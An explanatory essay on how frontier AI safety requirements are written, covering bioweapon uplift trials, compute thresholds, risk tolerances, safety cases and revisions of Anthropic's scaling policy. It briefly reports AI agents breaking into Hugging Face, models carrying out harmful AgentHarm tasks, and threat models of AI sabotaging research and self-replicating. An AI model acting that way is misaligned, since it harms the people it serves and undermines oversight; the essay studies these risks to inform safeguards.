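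Anthropic activated stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not shown that the model gave dangerous help. It called the step precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was rewriting its thresholds and described a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests were not enough to argue that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

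### What the wet-lab trial found

Anthropic did not name the trial, but its description fits the one in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which the Frontier Model Forum helped fund. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in summer 2025. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but no instructions for the experiments. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

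The participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed significance. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

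So few people finished that the researchers could learn little from the main comparison. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

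This makes a fivefold uplift on a typical task very unlikely among novices using the models of mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters had associated a future finding of that size with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. But it is unclear whether a 1.4-fold or a 2.6-fold uplift would count as "significant". Even a far larger trial with a precise result could not have established whether a company's threshold had been crossed, because no company had said how much uplift would count. The companies could have removed this part of the ambiguity before the trial began by wording their thresholds more precisely.

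By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on computer-based biology tasks. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and watching, may explain why this result differs from the wet-lab result. Participants in both groups of the wet-lab trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

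*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The trial partly supports this argument, since more than half of the people without AI succeeded at growing cells, a task the researchers had expected to require hands-on teaching. However, assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expected.

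The trial may also have underestimated how much the models could help. Two-fifths of the participants with access to them never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment would be an obvious thing to ask about. The results of such a trial depend on both the model and how people use it, and a determined attacker might practise for longer than eight weeks.

The models changed during the study. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August, about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before it ended. The results came out in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

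Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its assessment. Anthropic now faces the harder question of whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design a new weapon. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and found that this conclusion depended mostly on exercises with human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three for chemical weapons. In a report that WDBO covered, Anthropic itself wrote of its current models that "the evidence is no longer certain". A wet-lab trial with teams of experts would be more informative but harder to staff, and it is difficult to define success in advance for a weapon that nobody has made.

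### Short testing periods and late discoveries

A researcher who helped run the wet-lab trial wrote for METR (2026) that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it. METR's time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which should take a day in theory, but setup, elicitation, broken infrastructure and checks for cheating stretch it to at least one or two weeks. The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. The researcher considered skilled staff a tighter constraint than money and proposed running such trials about twice a year, alongside quick tests of every model.

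Under that schedule, some models will be in use before anyone has studied them properly. A company can add safeguards to a closed model when a trial finds a problem, but not to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Abilities can also appear after release without any change to the model. Outsiders may take months to build the tools that make a model more useful, and testers learn to use larger token budgets. The standard budget for FrontierMath rose from 100,000 tokens to a million, and McFadyen and colleagues then found further gains at ten million. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, so that protections start below the level of ability that testers consider dangerous.

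### Stating the effort behind a threshold

The same model can score below a threshold in a hurried test and above it in a thorough one, so a threshold means little unless the requirement also states how hard testers must try. Their effort should match what the feared attacker could do. If the concern is theft of the weights, testers need to fine-tune the model, because a thief could. If the concern is misuse by a customer of the public service, they need to try many prompts, make repeated attempts, and use the tools that customers can connect.

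A stopping rule could last longer than a fixed token budget, which would soon be out of date. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat when it rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. A developer could commit to raising the budget until the curve is that flat, and to not ruling out the capability based on a test that ends sooner. Under this rule, the hacking challenges could not have ruled out the capability for any of the ten models, even at 50 million tokens.

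The rule has a weakness because a curve that stays at zero is also flat. A model may fail a 20-step attack at every budget and still be one small improvement away from completing it. The requirement would therefore need to count partial progress too. It would also need to specify how many failed attempts are enough, since ten failures are still consistent with a success rate of 26%. It should also set a date for the next test, because better tools may change the result.

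Finally, the requirement must specify what happens if the testing period ends without a clear result. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. A company that commits to this default in advance removes its own incentive to test lightly, because a weak test no longer excuses it from protecting the model. The drawback is that some models will have safeguards they don't need, including filters that block legitimate questions from scientists.

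## Which requirements can be written without knowing the capabilities?

People can write some safety requirements for a general-purpose model without knowing anything about it. A government can require developers to report every model above a certain size, and a company can promise to test each model before release. Other requirements depend on facts that nobody knows yet about the model or the people who might misuse it. Company policies, laws and proposals contain six main kinds of requirement, which differ in how much someone needs to know to write them.

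### Risk tolerances

A risk tolerance sets how much risk of harm is acceptable and lets the developer decide how to stay within that limit. A clause might read, "The chance that someone uses our models to kill more than 1,000 people must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year." *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a similar template for cybercrime, which specifies an amount of economic damage and limits how much its likelihood may increase. British nuclear regulators already use this approach, treating a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

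Writing a clause that sets a risk tolerance requires knowing what society will accept, which doesn't depend on the model. Koessler and colleagues argue that a tolerance also guards against motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. A company with a finished model to sell has an obvious reason to find the model's risk tolerable.

To apply the clause, the company has to turn it into a limit on something it can influence, such as the number of attacks that its models assist. The calculation uses three quantities:

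- R is the tolerated probability per year, here 10⁻⁴.
- N is the average number of attempts per year in which attackers get real help from a model.
- p is the chance that one such attempt kills more than 1,000 people.

If there are N independent attempts in a year and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to Np when Np is small. To keep that chance below a limit R, the company needs N ≤ R/p.

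| Chance that an assisted attempt succeeds (p) | Attempts the tolerance allows (R/p) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | One every 1,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | One every 100 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | One every 10 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | Ten a year |

Nobody can supply a value for p. Aviation regulators worked out their failure rates from a long record of accidents, but there is no comparable record of mass killings with a model's help. The 2025 wet-lab trial estimated how much AI models helped novices with harmless laboratory tasks. Even a precise estimate would not have given the probability that an attacker also obtains a dangerous pathogen, produces enough of it, spreads it and avoids the police. A tolerance for added risk would be even harder to apply, because the company would need to know p both with and without the model's help.

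How strong the safeguards must be depends on the missing number, p. Suppose five people a year try to get a model's help with such an attack. The safeguards have to stop 98% of them if p is 1 in 1,000, and 99.8% if p is 1 in 100. A company that assumed the lower p when the higher one was correct would let through ten times as many attempts as its own tolerance allows.

Experience wouldn't reveal the mistake for a long time. If the true risk were 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times the tolerance, the chance of five years without an attack would still be 95%.

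Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable" and warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies set risk tolerances, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. This amounts to working backwards from a tolerated level of risk to a level of capability. If experts expect one assisted attempt every ten years, the sample clause allows p to be at most 1 in 1,000, so the capability threshold should be set at the level of ability that would push p above that limit. The inputs are still guesses, but writing them down lets other people dispute them.

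Few companies have gone this far. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one policy a score of 10% for quantifying its tolerance. That policy defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it attached no probability to either, so it did not rule out any level of risk.

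### If-then commitments

To write an if-then commitment, a company has to know of a hazard, a capability that would make it more likely, and safeguards that would be adequate. Setting a risk tolerance requires less knowledge, but the company can start following an if-then commitment without estimating p.

A 2024 version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold, CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it if it could "significantly assist" people with "basic STEM backgrounds" in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons. To judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attackers would have money and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

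"Significantly" has no number attached, and it is unclear what the number would measure. One model might double the share of novices who succeed, while another might halve the time needed by people who would have succeeded anyway. Both could count as significant help, but only the first increases the number of successful attackers. Other companies use "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum suggested that the industry agree on what such words mean.

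The phrase "basic STEM backgrounds" could describe a civil engineer or a second-year biology student, and a model might help the student reach a working result but not the engineer. Testers can therefore affect the outcome by choosing whom to recruit. OpenAI specified a basic *relevant* technical background, which would probably exclude the engineer. Google DeepMind referred to a "low-resourced actor", which describes the attacker's means more than their education.

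Under Anthropic's wording, "obtaining, producing, or deploying", help with a single step was enough to reach the threshold. Amazon's version required that a non-expert be able to produce *and* deploy a weapon reliably. A model that was good at finding suppliers but poor at laboratory work might cross Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's. Anthropic's wording also set no minimum harm, whereas Google DeepMind's referred to a mass casualty event.

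If testers always compared a new model with the latest public tools, each model might seem to add little, even as the total help available to an attacker kept growing. A fixed 2023 baseline prevents this. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason to fix a year, but adds that a fixed year may become too inflexible. A 2023 baseline is also hard to test against, because nobody can give volunteers a faithful copy of that year's internet. The control group in the wet-lab trial used the internet of 2025. Participants in the trial also worked for only eight weeks, while Anthropic's imagined attackers had a year.

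*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that such wording should lead evaluators with the same resources to the same verdict on a model. CBRN-3 meets this standard at the extremes. Everyone would agree about a model that couldn't explain what a virus is, or one that had guided several novices to a working weapon. Current models fall in between, where the verdict depends on how the evaluator interprets the words.

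*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews researchers' complaints that these thresholds are too loose to work as triggers and too vague for outsiders to verify. Pistillo proposes replacing them with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills that a dangerous ability requires. Evaluators would find it easier to agree about a component skill, but a model can have many of these skills long before it is dangerous, as happened with the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models passed. Benchmark scores have the same strength and weakness. METR found that xAI and Magic, a company that makes coding models, relied heavily on them, while Microsoft chose thresholds described in words because they are more flexible.

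Judgement can also decide when a threshold is met. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to a document dated the day before, its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. Announcing early is the cautious choice here, but a company free to count expected progress one year could count only observed progress the next. Observation is also becoming less helpful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,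 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The "then" half of an if-then commitment can also fail, if the model gains the ability before the safeguards are ready. A company can cover this case by promising to stop. Of the twelve policies METR compared, eight included conditions for halting deployment and seven for halting development.

### Triggers on training compute

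Governments have avoided these disputes over wording by setting thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Koessler and colleagues, the EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk and places stricter requirements on their providers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

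A developer can estimate the amount of computation used in training before training starts. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁵ operations. This estimate doesn't require designing a test or eliciting the model's best performance.

The drawback is that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that some used considerably less.

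On these figures, a rule that relied on 10²⁶ alone would not cover most of a leading company's models, though it might cover the strongest. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's count includes the later stages of training, and a reply points out that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more. The EU's figure would cover more models, though it is unclear how many more, because a model under 10²⁶ may be above or below 10²⁵.

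According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ figure had already left one serious incident outside regulation. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has proposed since June 2026 that the figure be lowered to 10²⁵. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors.

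David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10²⁵ cutoff could impose costs on smaller developers and so favour rich ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his estimate that the cutoff is about 100 times below the compute of leading models. Anthropic's disclosure a few days later weakens that part of the objection: if some frontier models used less than 10²⁶ operations, the proposed cutoff is less than ten times below them. The concern about cost still stands, and how serious it is depends on what the law requires of models above the cutoff. A small company could probably afford to run a standard set of tests, but not to defend its model weights against a foreign intelligence service.

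Any fixed figure will also go out of date. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and a developer could reach it without crossing California's threshold. Training compute also excludes the computing power used to run a model. The AI Security Institute found that longer tasks need larger computing budgets, so a customer who pays for more computing may get abilities that could not be predicted from the training figure.

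Pretraining loss is another possible trigger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, so it avoids one weakness of counting operations. But Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A model could become much more dangerous in that stage while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

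Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only as an initial filter, to pick out models that need a closer look. Errors do less harm when compute is used this way. There is still good reason to set the trigger low and keep the duties attached to it light, because a trigger that is too high can leave a dangerous model unexamined, while one that is too low leads to some unnecessary testing.

### Duties of process

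A duty of process specifies what the developer must do without specifying the result. An example is "The company must test every model for dangerous capabilities before release and at least every two months during training." Whoever writes this requirement has to know roughly what a good test looks like, but not what the results will be. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared specified when or how often the company would run tests, and seven included an intention to bring out the model's full ability.

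Outsiders can use records to check much of a developer's compliance with a testing duty. They can compare the test date with the release date, count the attempts and look up the token budget. Development assurance in aviation is a similar duty.

A developer can perform every step and still learn little, for example by running a weak test on time or choosing tests that the model is unlikely to pass. More detailed duties help, such as raising the token budget until scores stop rising, but each detail can become obsolete. A duty to test also doesn't oblige anyone to act on the results, so it has to be combined with an if-then commitment or another rule about how to respond.

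METR found only one element in all twelve policies, a process for updating the policy. The companies evidently expected to learn things that would make them rewrite their requirements.

### Fixed precautions

Some measures are sensible for almost any model. A company could promise to keep every model's weights encrypted, to have two people approve each copy, and to be able to withdraw any model within an hour. To make this promise, the company only needs to know that models can be stolen and can turn out to be dangerous. The FAA's design rules for evacuation equipment are similar.

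Fixed precautions work against hazards that nobody has listed, because no test has to find the danger first. Their weakness is that one level of protection has to suit every model. Security that would stop a well-funded thief is wasted on a model with very limited abilities. The promise to withdraw any model within an hour would also rule out all open-weight releases, including harmless ones.

For AI agents, engineers can build a fixed precaution into the software as a rule for when the agent must stop. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, published a study of such a rule in September. Engineers decide before deployment when an agent may act alone, when it must switch to something safer, and when it must hand over to a person. The decision depends on an index, capped at 1, that rises as the agent's dealings with its user go badly:

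index = P × S / T

P starts at 0.1 and grows by about 16% each time the agent prompts the user. S is higher when the user responds slowly, refuses or gives up. T is the user's remaining trust, which falls as the index rises. The agent has to take a protective step when the index reaches 0.6 and call for human help at a higher, critical level.

Almohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that reminds an elderly person to take medicine. The person takes 15 seconds to respond instead of the normal 5, which makes S about 1.58. The index is 0.27 after two unanswered prompts, so the agent carries on. It is 0.56 after five, and a sixth would take it past 0.6.

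The researchers ran 100 simulations in which the agent's sensor had frozen. With the full rule, no run ended in what they counted as a silent failure, compared with 96% for an agent that relied on its sensor alone. The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because an agent with only a frozen sensor can hardly notice trouble, and all the data were synthetic. The result also depended on the limit the engineers chose. When the researchers raised it from 0.6 to 0.8, two of the five safety properties they checked failed in nearly every run.

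Almohammadi and colleagues then applied the rule to recordings of seven language models given 208 scenarios from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a user asks an agent to do something harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose from 84.1% to 90.9%, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 95.5% to 100%. The other five models had refused less than 7% of the time, and their rates changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The researchers say those models carried out the harmful task before the index reached the limit.

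These measurements are rough. For most of the models, the researchers searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot", which undercounts refusals. They had also assigned a severity to each category of harm in advance, so the rule depended on someone having listed the dangers. And they applied the rule to recordings, so they don't know how the agents would have behaved under it. Still, the difference between the two groups of models is large. The rule helped the models that were already fairly safe and did almost nothing for the least safe ones, which weakens the case for precautions that ignore capabilities and behaviour.

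### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given use. A policy could include this requirement: "The company may release a model only after an independent reviewer accepts its argument that the release keeps risk within the stated tolerance." An author can write this years before the model's capabilities are known because it doesn't mention any specific capability, test or safeguard.

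A duty to show that a model is safe can be written before its capabilities are known and stay the same as models improve, because the developer supplies the argument and evidence later. The developer starts with the main claim and divides it into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. For biological weapons, it might first claim that the model can't give serious help, and cite capability tests that the model failed. Once a model passes those tests, the developer needs a different argument. It might claim that its filters block nearly all dangerous requests, that few people can get around them, and that the developer would notice and stop those who did. Each of these claims needs its own experiment.

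Safety cases also shift the burden of proof to the company. If a test is inconclusive, a company with an if-then commitment can say that the model hasn't reached the threshold, unless the policy has a default for unclear results. A company that must present a safety case can't release the model until it fills the gap that the inconclusive test leaves in its argument. Pistillo proposes that companies commit to safety cases at several points in development, choose safeguards according to how convincing each case is, and update their policies with what they learn.

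Much then depends on the reviewer, because an outsider may not be able to see the evidence. For example, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, examines part of a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic that relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Someone with only the published report could have judged whether the argument was coherent, but not whether the evidence was sound.

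A well-built argument can also omit a hazard that neither the developer nor the reviewer thought of. Showing that a model is "safe enough" raises the same problem as risk tolerances, because a developer would need a value for p to show that the annual risk is below 1 in 10,000. In practice, the developer will argue something weaker, such as that the model adds little to what attackers already have, and the reviewer will have to decide whether that is enough.

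### Precise rules or broad principles

Whoever writes these requirements also has to choose how specific to make each one. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules, such as a requirement that developers test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who doesn't yet know which behaviour would help, but enforcing them costs more.

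Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties supervise closely how developers apply them, and quickly build up the regulators' expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time, and a few could be rules from the start. This advice rests on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing fast.
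- Many safety practices are new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators are better at assessing what companies do than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

If some of these are wrong, they write, heavier use of rules might be better.

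Little more than a year after California adopted the 10²⁶ figure, most of a leading company's new models were below it, which supports Schuett and colleagues' warning about rules. But two of the assumptions together create a problem for principles. If developers have the wrong incentives and regulators know too little to object, developers can decide for themselves what a broad principle means. The proposal from Schuett and colleagues therefore depends on the close supervision they ask for. Without it, an outdated rule may be safer than a principle that nobody can enforce. The case for specific rules is even stronger in a voluntary policy, because the company usually interprets its own wording.

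However, a specific requirement can't always be checked. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year is as specific as a compute limit, but only the compute limit can be compared with a known number.

| Kind of requirement | What its author must know | Can the author write it early? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | How much harm society will accept | Yes | Hardly, because nobody knows how likely an assisted attack is to succeed |
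| If-then commitment | A hazard, the ability that brings it closer, and adequate safeguards | Partly; the hazard is easier to write than the exact trigger or the safeguards | In clear cases, or if the wording includes a test |
| Compute trigger | Roughly how compute relates to ability | Yes, but the figure soon dates | Yes, with access to training records |
| Duty of process | What a good test looks like | Yes, though details need updating | Yes for whether a test took place, less easily for its quality |
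| Fixed precaution | What limits harm from almost any model | Yes | Yes for whether it is in place, but its effect varies between models |
| Duty to present a safety case | Who should judge the argument, and by what standard | Yes | Only by a capable reviewer who can see the developer's evidence |

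## What became of the thresholds Anthropic wrote in advance?

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. It has the longest record of any AI company of writing safety requirements in advance and then changing them.

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was for the models of 2023, and the stricter ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people with modest resources make biological weapons. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a changelog that lists the company's revisions, usually with reasons.

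### October 2024: looser rules for testing

The 2023 policy relied on tests that Anthropic chose in advance. Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to argue, using the best evidence at the time, that each model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. Anthropic said it made the change because fixed tests could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

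Anthropic also stopped requiring testers to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and to leave a sixfold buffer between a model and a threshold. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic tested again whenever effective compute grew fourfold, so a model that only just cleared the buffer would still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold at its next test. In version 2.0, Anthropic instead asked testers to match the efforts of likely attackers and to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results.

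Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that nobody knew enough to say how large the buffer should be. Later experience supports the first point, since testers' token budgets have grown enormously. The second is less convincing, because not knowing the right size is also a reason to keep a generous buffer. An outsider with access to the records could have checked whether Anthropic kept a sixfold margin, but the company itself judges what counts as "sufficiently far".

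Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. A longer interval matters more when models improve quickly. Models' time horizon on cyber tasks grows about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six, at the rate the AI Security Institute later estimated.

The last major change concerned autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. In the 2023 policy, this ability automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 made it a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now believed that the level of ability it had described didn't require ASL-3.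 That may well be right, but it means the 2023 threshold was a stopgap, and anyone who relied on it as a considered judgement about danger was mistaken.

### Spring 2025: two changes before ASL-3 took effect

In its early policy, Anthropic also promised that by the time it developed models that needed one level of safeguards, it would have defined the tests for the next level. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, and said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so defining them level by level added needless complexity.

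This is a fair description of how models develop, since a model can be close to a biological threshold and far from one about AI research. But the old promise had a deadline, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 less than two months after dropping that promise. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, says the company never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards such thresholds were supposed to trigger.

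Anthropic made the second change even later, about a week before it activated ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard defines which thieves Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. It originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning exceptionally skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

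Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who had led the work on password-locked models, objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement at the last minute. The new exclusion covered employees with access to systems that process model weights. He pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees that was, so the change could be much larger than it sounded.

Anthropic based its reasoning on the threats behind ASL-3. In its biological scenario, large numbers of people used a model without safeguards, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets around a model's protections, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so in its view they hardly affected the risk. For the other threshold linked to ASL-3 security, on automated AI research, the main threat was AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside,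 which doesn't require theft either.

The first part of this argument has a gap. A single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone a model without safeguards, and the company couldn't withdraw it. Anthropic may have considered this too unlikely to matter, but it didn't say so in the changelog. The timing also weakened Anthropic's case. The argument didn't depend on new test results, so Anthropic could have made it months earlier, before it had to meet the standard.

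### February 2026: the end of the pause commitment

Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It removed the future tiers of safeguards and Anthropic's earlier description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That description had implied that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't build the safeguards in time.

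Anthropic replaced the thresholds with two lists. One contains what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also added Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the danger from its current models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets nonbinding public goals.

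Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that the risk to the world depends on every leading developer. If one company pauses development to build safeguards and the others carry on, it said, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that paused also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, so its pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

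Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. It wrote that it had hoped governments would act as models approached dangerous thresholds, but they had moved slowly, and unclear test results made them harder to persuade. It added that one company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards it had envisaged, and cited a RAND report which found that the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have solved its problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

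The collective-action argument depends on what would happen if one company paused alone. If competitors carried on, the pause might achieve little. But Williams and Freund suggest that it would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted others to act. No leading company had tried it, so there was little evidence either way. Any of the leading companies could also make Anthropic's argument about its rivals, and if they all did, none would pause.

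Anthropic tried to deal with this through promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match a very capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match their standard and delay if necessary. Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the case the collective-action argument is about. Version 3.1 of the policy, in April, added that Anthropic might consider pausing in other situations too.

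The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version broadened this escape clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and they say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pause commitment was binding.

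### Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's mixed verdict

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post. He accepted that the new version's biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause. One of his arguments for the change was that, under the old policy, declaring a higher threshold met could have forced Anthropic to stop work or adopt very expensive safeguards. This gave the people judging the evidence a reason to conclude that the model had not met the threshold, which could mislead the public about the risk. He argued that the company can more easily be honest when a declaration has less severe consequences.

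The problem is real, but removing the cost is only one way to deal with it. An aircraft maker also loses a lot of money if its aircraft fails certification, and the usual remedy is to have the FAA decide whether it passes. AI companies had no such regulator in February 2026, and Karnofsky wrote that sufficient regulation didn't look likely.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite and became more positive after studying it. They saw three options for a company that couldn't meet its own requirements in time:

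- It could keep the commitment and actually pause, which in Anthropic's view would leave it behind.
- It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would encourage it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
- It could drop the commitment openly and add other measures.

They preferred the last option and valued the Risk Reports, especially because the reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses internally and hasn't released.

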